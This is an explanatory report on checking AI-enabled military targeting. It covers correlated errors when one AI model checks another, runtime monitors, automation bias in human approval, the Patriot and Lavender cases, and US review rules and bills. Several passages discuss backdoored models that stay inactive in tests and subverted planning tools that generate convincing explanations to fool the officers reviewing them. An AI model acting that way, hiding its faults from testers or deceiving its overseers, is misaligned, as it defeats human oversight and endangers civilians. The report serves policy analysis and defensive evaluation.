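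About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Several students made the same geometry mistakes, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This happened even among students at different universities. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared failures.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and its designers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered a single small problem, and its designers claimed only that a second program might add less than the multiplication suggests, not that it was useless.

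AI models seem to share errors even more, which would matter if an army wanted a second language model to review the planning tool's proposals. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

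*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a vote doesn't identify which model is right.

It is hard to predict which models will share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. This is a reason to doubt that better models will make better checkers, though the models compared are now old.

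Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the usual remedy, which is to choose a checker from a different family of models. They asked 15 models to judge whether statements were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false one. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both are wrong is

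p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the product described earlier, and the second is the effect of shared errors. In one set of measurements, choosing a checker from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, joint errors rose slightly. This is because a checker from another family may make more mistakes of its own, which increases the first term.

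For rare errors, the second term can dominate. If a model wrongly accepts 1 vehicle in 1,000, a checker wrongly accepts 1 in 100, and the correlation between their errors is 0.26, the formula gives about 1 wrong release in 1,200, barely better than using no checker. Nobody has shown that this correlation applies to pictures of vehicles or to errors this rare, so the figure only illustrates how sensitive the result is to correlation.

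Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, both models could be asked whether a vehicle is military and, separately, whether it is civilian. If both answer yes to both questions, both must have made a mistake. But if both answer that a civilian lorry is military and not civilian, the method can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

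### The regress argument

These results support a more general objection to automatic checks. The munition may label an object wrongly, so something has to check what the object is. Any automatic check that can tell a radar vehicle from a lorry in a picture has to be a trained model. But a trained model can be wrong in ways that nobody can rule out, so it needs a check too, and so does the next one. On this argument, adding checks never produces one that people can trust without a further check.

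The argument fails for claims that a program can settle by comparing records, such as those about position, time limits and authority, because engineers can completely verify code that simple. The code still needs correct inputs. If an enemy jams or falsifies the navigation signal that gives the munition's position, a correct program will approve a dive outside the square. Protecting that input doesn't require a trained model. Engineers can use conventional equipment, such as motion sensors that estimate position without an outside signal.

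A check depends much more on trained models when it has to verify what the target is. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that a monitor with logical rules needs a way to turn sensor data into statements such as "this is a radar vehicle". When the data are pictures, that usually takes additional trained models, which can be brittle and may not capture what the rule means. Their solution compares new pictures with reference pictures, but it measures similarity in a representation learned by a neural network. A clear formula may therefore still depend on a model for the meaning of its terms.

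Even here, the argument doesn't account for checks that solve an easier problem. *Perception Simplex* checks only whether something is in front of a car, not what it is. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) established strict limits on what a conventional program can detect with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They noted that nobody had been able to do this for neural networks.

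The munition could use the same idea to test something that must be true of any radar vehicle. If the vehicles are 12 metres long, a lidar program could reject anything shorter than 11 metres or longer than 13, and it would need no training. Suppose it rejects 90% of the model's false detections and accepts 99% of the real radar vehicles. The 1.9 correct and 4 false detections in the search area then fall to 1.88 and 0.4, and the share that are correct rises from one in three to more than four in five.

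This check would work just as well against a backdoor if the object was the wrong length. But it would accept an inflatable decoy of the right length, or a city bus, which is about 12 metres long. A receiver for the radar's signal would reject the bus, and would also reject the decoy unless the enemy had fitted it with a transmitter. Tests of this kind can rule an object out, but one that passes them all may still not be a radar vehicle.

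The last step of the argument is also weaker than it seems, because a second model that needs checking can still be useful if it catches some of the first one's errors. An infrared model from another maker, trained on different pictures, would probably catch many. The army would have to measure how often both models fail on the same vehicle, then repeat the measurement with decoys designed to fool both. The resulting rate of joint failure under known conditions would be useful, though it would not give certainty. Zheng and colleagues add that a perception model should report "unknown" when conditions differ from those it was designed for, so that the monitor can start the fallback. That helps with fog or a dirty lens, but not with a subverted model, which would not report the problem.

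A target's status and the harm an attack would cause are the hardest things to check without relying on another trained model. Measurements of length or radio signals can't show whether a building is still a barracks. Strict limits on the age of observations or the number of people nearby avoid the need to judge this, but they also stop many lawful attacks. To allow more of those attacks, a person or a machine has to interpret the scene. If another trained model does this, the army again has to measure how often the two models make the same mistake.

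## Human approval as a check

A person can interpret scenes that a simple program can't. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the American campaign against Iran, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). He also said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. A person who has only seconds to approve a target may not find out much about it.

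Suppose the army changes the invented attack so that the munition cannot dive until an officer presses a button. The officer sees the camera picture, with a box around the vehicle and the label "radar vehicle, 97%". The picture gives the officer evidence of what the vehicle is and, if people are in view, of the expected harm. It doesn't show how old the intelligence behind the square is, or whether a family is in the farmhouse.

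In the original search area, the model made 1.9 correct detections and 4 false ones, so 32% were correct. Suppose the officer, looking at the same picture as the model, rejects a quarter of the false detections and 5% of the correct ones. The share that are correct rises to 38%. If the officer has the same button and legal responsibility but also a reading from a receiver that detects the radar's signal, and so rejects 90% of the false detections, the share rises to 82%.

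### Control, judgment and the power to stop

Since 2013 the British organisation Article 36 has campaigned for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the phrase has become common in diplomacy. According to The Cove, a website for professional discussion in the Australian army, 42 states supported it in a joint statement in September 2025. The United States prefers a phrase from its 2012 directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

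"Control" suggests that a person can still affect each attack. "Judgment" can come earlier, when a commander chooses the weapon, the area and the time. An "appropriate" level of judgment may be low for some weapons. The officer who approved the 10 km square exercised judgment in this sense but had no control over which vehicle the munition hit. Critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, object that the American phrase is undefined. Supporters of the other phrase also disagree about what makes control meaningful.

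In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to prevent unlawful attacks when the machine fails, make someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent decides. Only the first requires the person to find out whether the machine is right.

They also distinguish five levels of control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
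2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

The basic version of the invented attack is at level 5, and the officer's button moves it to level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default and allow less human control only as internationally agreed exceptions, which could include level 3 for planned attacks on known targets. They count loitering and learned decision-making as reasons for more human control, so they would probably consider the button insufficient.

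Levels 3 and 4 differ most when the person does nothing. If the enemy jams the radio link, a munition that needs approval does not attack, but one that is only supervised does. The same happens if the officer is busy with another screen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that supervision with the power to stop an attack fails under real conditions. Requiring approval is safer in this respect, but the advantage disappears if the officer approves attacks out of habit.

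### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to follow a wrong instruction, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people miss events that a computer aid fails to report, and how often they follow its wrong instructions, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% on the same events for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

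Experience may not help much. In an earlier simulator study, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues showed airline pilots a false message about an engine fire while the other instruments indicated no fire. Nearly all the pilots who received it shut down the engine. Many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there, so an operator's recollection may not reliably explain why an attack went ahead.

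The experiment that most resembles targeting is *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark, and had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot commented on their answer and let them change it. Its comments were random, but when it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is what guessing would produce.

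These participants were civilians who had seen each picture for less than a second, so they had good reason to doubt their memories and give some weight to a second opinion. However, an officer looking at a blurred vehicle through a drone's camera may be just as unsure, and a subverted model could exploit that uncertainty.

Horowitz and Kahn tested a larger and more varied group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them worse at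 checking an AI's advice.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that testing a model alone reveals little about how people use AI under time pressure and in a military hierarchy. It adds that developers optimise many language models to engage their users, which can encourage deference. An army should therefore test the officer and the planning tool together, and deliberately make some of the tool's proposals wrong.

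Explanations are a common remedy, and Amoroso and Tamburrini want the law to require weapons that can explain their choices. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct, though they tested civilian tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. The planning tool would also be generating its own explanations, so a subverted tool could produce convincing ones.

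### The Patriot missile in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can operate with a crew's approval or automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent the aircraft an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply, perhaps because the aircraft's equipment had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board.

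The British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for this class of missile were too broad, because its designers had based them on missiles from around the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than usual. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The board also thought if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed.

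The crew did make a decision, and they had a second piece of evidence, the missing reply. But that evidence was weak, since an enemy missile and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder are both silent. Waiting would also have seemed dangerous to a crew who believed a missile was flying towards their radar.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track had appeared on the crews' screens, and headquarters told the batteries to make their launchers ready. One battery was in automatic mode, so its launchers could fire once they were ready. Headquarters had meant to prepare for a decision to fire, but the battery fired before anyone made one.

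A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. In the main phase of the war, the batteries faced nine missile attacks and wrongly destroyed two aircraft. If we count these as eleven engagements, 18% were against friends. The error rate looks excellent, at about one per 20,000, only when measured against the roughly 41,000 missions that coalition aircraft flew. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

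### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. His account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) uses this account as an example for legal analysis, but warns that the facts are disputed and the military may not have used the systems as described.

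According to the report, Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a chosen threshold as a target. The operator then checked only whether the person was male and, if so, added him to the target list. The armed groups had no known female operatives, so a woman proposed as a target had to be a mistake. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted operators when a target reached his home, where the attack would follow. Some officers reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each approval.

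A proposed target's sex is evidence that an operator may be able to establish without relying on Lavender's rating, but it doesn't rule out much. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If half of those 100 are women, rejecting the women leaves 950 people, about 5% of them wrongly proposed. But a system that learned from known operatives, all of them men, would probably make most of its mistakes about men. If 90 of the 100 are men, rejecting the women leaves 990 people, about 9% of them wrongly proposed.

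The report also said that the military had examined several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct and then let officers rely on the list. A sample like this can establish an error rate, but it doesn't show which of the other names on the list are wrong.

The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Cove, it acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", designed to aid human analysis, not replace it. It called the report's figures baseless. It told The Guardian that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Wolf notes that Israel also argues that the wider targeting process must be considered, which it says verifies targets just as it would without AI.

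If analysts followed those directives, they checked more than whether the target was a man. The directives may also have required a proper examination that some units skipped under pressure. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without records of what the analysts looked at for each target and for how long. The Cove similarly concludes that the procedure was inadequate for the pace of the war if the magazine's version is right, and adequate but not documented well enough for independent review if the military's version is right.

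Even a careful operator would have controlled only part of the process. Wolf distinguishes between deciding that a class of people may lawfully be attacked, choosing the features that indicate membership, classifying each person, and later finding that person. Each step can go wrong independently. If a man on the list gave his phone to his brother, an operator who had correctly confirmed the man's membership could still approve an attack on the brother. Wolf therefore argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, including to choices made before the operator sees a name.

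### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts.

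A joint statement published in June by Amnesty International USA argues that human review risks becoming a "rubber stamp" when militaries use AI to identify targets quickly and routinely. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately leaves too little time to verify targets cannot use the lack of time as a legal excuse.

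None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon, which had made its case to another House committee in May. Stanley (2026) testified that the developers of Maven had worked alongside soldiers to build tools that "amplify human judgment", and that coordinating targets in the Middle East now took hours instead of weeks. That could well improve decisions if officers use the saved time to look at more evidence, but the number of hours saved can't show whether they do.

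### Turning approval into a real check

The most important requirement is evidence that did not pass through the model. In the invented attack, the receiver had a much larger effect than the officer's second look at the same picture. The Cove proposes that a legal officer ask, before each attack, whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". A House bill introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The wording of such a rule matters because an outdated database entry, like the one reported at Minab, would also count as a non-AI source.

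The Cove also suggests a second approving officer for attacks with a high risk to civilians. This helps against carelessness, but two officers who read the same screen can both mistake the same decoy for a real target.

The approver also needs enough time. In the Tornado case, a short delay would probably have corrected the classification. Wolf notes that if each review takes longer, the same number of operators can process fewer targets, but an army can add operators. For the 1,000 targets that US forces hit in the first day of the Iran campaign, ten minutes of review each would take 167 hours, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. At twenty seconds each, one officer could review them all in under six hours. The extra officers would be cheap compared with the weapons, although new drone flights to observe each target would not be.

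A limit on cases per hour protects the time officers have for each case when the planning tool produces more proposals than expected. Officers also need breaks. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its hand, a task modelled on wartime radar watches. They missed more of the jumps after about half an hour. His experiment didn't measure how many targets an officer can review per hour, so an army would have to find the limit by measuring how its own officers' errors increase with workload.

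Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target object in cluttered pictures similar to luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same holds for approving attacks, officers will miss a larger share of the planning tool's mistakes as the tool improves.

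Airports add artificial pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch. An army could likewise plant wrong targets among those that a planning tool proposes to an officer. The software would have to mark them where the officer can't see, so that a monitor blocks the attack even if the officer approves it. By the 3/n rule, an officer who rejects 60 planted targets in a row probably misses fewer than 5% of such errors. Showing an officer 60 planted targets would take about 100 hours of duty, at twelve proposals an hour with one in twenty planted. The result would apply only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

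Finally, refusing must not damage an officer's career. The evidence for this is more indirect. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Commanders who instead count approvals per shift encourage officers to approve. Permission to refuse may not be enough, either. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that airline crews broke off only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches that company rules required them to abandon. Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing refusals in military units that protect officers who refuse with refusals in units that don't.

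### When people are the weaker part

People can make mistakes even when the machine's data are correct. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. An automatic comparison of the crew's reports with the ship's data could have alerted the captain to the discrepancy before he fired.

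This is a good argument for letting machines check people as well. It is a weaker argument for removing the person, because the two may make different mistakes, and requiring both to agree can then prevent some mistaken attacks. It also stops more attacks that should go ahead. An officer who rejects 5% of correct detections lets some real radars survive, and those radars may guide missiles at friendly aircraft.

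Some defensive systems leave no time for human approval. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers nine kilometres in ten seconds, and a ship's crew can't study evidence in that time. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore accept level 4, in which a human supervises the system and can stop it, for systems that defend people in a ship or base, such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition of religious leaders that wants mandatory human approval still accepts an exception for missile defence.

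The Patriot was such a defensive system, so the exception doesn't remove the danger. Under the exception, people have to check earlier, when they decide which mode to use, what the software may classify as a missile and where friendly aircraft will fly. They can also switch off automatic fire when many friendly aircraft are flying and few missiles are coming.

The munition in the invented attack has no similar need for speed. It can circle for forty minutes, and its target is a parked radar vehicle, not an incoming weapon. If the officer needs five minutes to compare the picture with a signal reading and a recent photograph, the munition can usually wait, although the vehicle may drive away. If jamming cuts the link, the safe default is for the munition to keep circling and eventually abandon the attack. An army that expects heavy jamming will be tempted to let the munition dive without approval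 instead, which would remove the officer's check in exactly those attacks where an enemy is actively interfering.

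## What present rules require reviewers to verify

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and sets out what they must verify. They approve a type of weapon rather than each attack, so they could approve the munition in the invented attack years before anyone draws the square it will search.

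### The two reviews under Directive 3000.09

The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research carry out the first review with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They have to verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force
- the weapon will finish an attack within the intended time and area, or else break off or get further input from an operator
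- its design and intended use take account of the risks to people and objects that are not targets
- safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity will keep failures rare and limit the damage they do
- there is a plan to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy
- there is a plan to follow the department's ethical principles for AI
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

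Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research as a reviewer, and the reviewers need results instead of plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon's performance, operators must have suitable training and a readable interface, and engineers must have shown that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause it to fail. Lawyers then review the weapon again.

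Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, though not from testing. The exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so they would probably cover the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. They also cover semi-autonomous weapons with no mode designed to work autonomously.

Under this last exemption, the munition no longer needs senior review if the army adds an approval button and removes the mode in which it dives unaided. But the button adds little if the officer sees only the model's own picture, so a weak human check can replace a review that might have revealed its weakness.

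The deputy secretary of defense can waive any of the reviews except the legal review for urgent military need. Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report such waivers to Congress, with the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

The Pentagon appears never to have published how many weapons have gone through the reviews. When the Associated Press asked in 2023 whether the Pentagon was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, a spokeswoman would not say. Congress has since required an annual report on the approval and deployment of such weapons. Without public figures, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews stop bad designs, approve everything, or rarely happen because most weapons are exempt.

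### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what reviewers must verify.

The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national security AI. The Pentagon, working through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them to two White House officials. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they did. The White House allowed for classified methods and required publication only "where appropriate", so a complete set could exist without the public knowing.

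The new directive could be stricter or looser. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews. It also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the testing methods follow that definition, testers would have to try the munition's model in snow even if its specification mentioned only summer.

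### The Coons–Reed bill

On 8 June, Democratic U.S. senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would put much of the directive into law and make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The two reviews would remain, but the under secretary for research would be responsible for both, and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary for policy would lose the formal role the directive gives that office.

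Before development, the under secretary would verify that the design includes protection against tampering. Before fielding, the under secretary would verify that this protection is in place and that someone is watching for changes in the weapon's environment, use and "data inputs". For the munition, such a change might be a new camera that produces sharper pictures than the ones its model learned from. The bill does not specify how large a change would require grounding the weapon.

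Each verification under the Coons–Reed bill would be valid for three years, whereas the directive sets no expiry date. The bill would also require reviews of some older weapons that earlier rules exempted. But it would treat any "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified too, without defining similarity. If the munition's maker retrained the model to recognise repainted vehicles, the airframe, warhead and type of target would stay the same. An official could therefore reasonably call the new version similar, even though every parameter in the model may have changed.

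The bill is also looser on legal review, because it would let the under secretary temporarily waive the updated review during a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". An army is most likely to want such a waiver when it is about to use the weapon. The clause allows a waiver "for longer than one year", though a reader might expect a one-year limit.

A separate route covers weapons that nobody continuously monitors, such as a munition that keeps searching after jamming cuts its radio link. The secretary of defense would have to complete the review and determine that the weapon is safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous supervision. The secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

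The comparison with supervised weapons is a sensible test, and the committees' veto is a real check from outside the Pentagon. However, the notice only has to describe the weapon's intended use, so the committees might have to decide without seeing any test results. The exemption may also go further than its drafters intended. The bill's testing requirements apply to systems covered by its general policy, and the exemption removes a weapon from that policy. Read literally, the exemption would free a weapon that nobody monitors from the bill's rules on testing later software changes.

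It is unclear whether the bill would cover the planning tool. It applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which suggests it would, but it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A lawyer could use the exemption to argue that a tool that only proposes search areas needs no review.

### The Schiff bill

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on the same day. Like the directive, the bill would require three senior officials to jointly verify a weapon before development and three to do so before fielding. The Pentagon would also have to name a commander for every attack or class of attacks who is accountable regardless of how much AI contributed to choosing the target.

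A previous approval would not cover a variant if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "materially differ". The directive has a similar rule for substantial differences. Retraining the munition's model for repainted vehicles would probably count as a material difference, since both the algorithm and the enemy's countermeasures would have changed. The new version would then need two more reviews.

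The Schiff bill also goes further on testing. It calls for guidance that includes red-team attacks under realistic conditions, and it would require quarterly cybersecurity tests and trials that include realistic civilian activity. The bill makes it optional to test whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that such testing matters a great deal.

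Under the clause, an uncrewed weapon that lost its communications would not be allowed to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The munition would probably have to abandon its search, because nobody had selected the particular vehicle. But the clause also refers to "general classes" of targets, so the army might argue that an officer who ordered attacks on air-defence radar vehicles had already selected all of them.

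The defensive exemption would be narrower than the directive's. A supervised system protecting a base would need the full review if its engagement zone included a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. The Pentagon would also have to review weapons already in use and stop using any it could not certify as compliant.

Schiff's bill exempts systems that are not weapons and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, so it would not cover the planning tool. The reported failure at Minab was an outdated entry in a target database, and the bill's two reviews would not have examined that database.

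### The 2027 defence act

The Coons–Reed bill had the better chance of becoming law because the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of it in its draft of the annual defence act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's version would also require ways for people to intervene, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. The collection would be valuable for validation because units could learn from each other's near misses which conditions to test.

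The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In July, a vote to begin debating it in the full Senate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July. The House committee's draft had called for rules on AI that supports "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That wording would cover the planning tool much more clearly than either Senate bill.

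On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text for the act. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day. The act had therefore not yet become law.

The committee's announcement does not mention autonomous weapons, so it does not show whether the Coons–Reed provisions survived. The research and testing part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no section heading about reviews of autonomous weapons. This is only weak evidence that the provisions were dropped, because the Coons–Reed bill would amend acquisition law, which the act covers in a different part.

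### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the main international rule on reviewing weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

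Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether users can direct it at a specific military objective. Whether users can direct the munition this way depends on test results and on the search area, since the same model would make ten times as many false detections over the town as over the original square. A legal reviewer might therefore approve the munition only for areas with few civilian vehicles, or only with a second sensor.

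Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews or show them to anyone else. It also leaves open how much a weapon can change before it counts as new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews, which is only advisory, recommends one when a state modifies an existing weapon in a way that alters its function, or modifies a weapon that has already passed a legal review. If the munition has already passed a review, the guide would call for another after its model is retrained, even though its function is still to attack radar vehicles. That makes sense, because retraining can change which objects the munition mistakes for radar vehicles.

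It is also not settled whether a planning tool is a "means or method of warfare". Klaudia Klonowska argued in a 2022 article on Article 36 that states should review decision-support systems because they shape decisions about the use of force. On that reading, lawyers would have to examine both the tool that chose the square and the munition that searched it.

Britain is a party to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds it. The Ministry of Defence described its procedure in *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). Military lawyers at its Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre advise at several stages of a purchase, so they can raise problems before the design is final. They also consider how the law is likely to develop during the weapon's service life. Britain doesn't normally publish the reviews, so their quality is as hard to judge as that of the American ones.

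Since 2024, the ministry has also had a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which covers military AI in general. For a planning tool, this is an advantage over the American directive, because rules on assurance apply even if the tool doesn't qualify as a weapon. But the lawyers who review a weapon still depend on the testers. If a backdoor stays inactive in every trial, the legal review will rest on the same misleading results as the other approvals.

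### The staff who do the testing

Under the Coons–Reed bill, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work "against adaptive adversaries". Congress set up the director's office to oversee realistic tests independently of the people who develop and buy weapons. Independent testers are less likely to share the developers' mistaken assumptions, just as a munition's second sensor is less likely to share the first one's flaws if it comes from another maker.

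In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Press reports at the time put its previous staff at 94, not counting contractors, so the order cut it by about half. Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that the cut would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. It leaves fewer people to question how the military services design their tests, though it won't necessarily reduce the number of tests, since the services carry out many of them themselves.

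The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, but Congress may not agree. The House text from December has sections on the office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports, and regional test hubs.

Suppose the military has 40 autonomous weapons, each gets a software update every month, and checking an update takes one person two weeks. The 480 updates a year would take 960 weeks of work. If each person works 46 weeks a year, that requires 21 people, almost half of a 46-person office. This doesn't include the work of examining new weapons. Automatic tests could reduce the work considerably, but someone has to design them and investigate the failures they find.

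### How the rules compare with the threats

The American rules cover ordinary errors most completely, which realistic tests can measure. They also cover enemy deception fairly well, because testers have to account for adversary actions. They are much weaker on subversion before a weapon is finished.

| Problem | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill | Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy uses decoys | Tests must include enemy actions, and the weapon must work against adversaries who adapt | The same | The same, plus guidance on red-team attacks |
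| Someone alters the approved model | Protection against tampering | Protection against tampering | Protection against tampering, plus quarterly cyber tests |
| The training data contained a backdoor | No specific search | No specific search | No specific search |
| The maker retrains the model | New review if the change is substantial | No new review for up to three years if the version is similar enough | New review if the change is material |
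| The planning tool uses an old target record | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |

The reviews also cover some of the seven claims that must be true before an attack better than others. Recognition tests bear on identity, and limits on time and area bear on position. The legal reviews and the analysis of risks to non-targets bear on harm. But a weapon can pass every review and still be assigned a map square based on ten-year-old intelligence.

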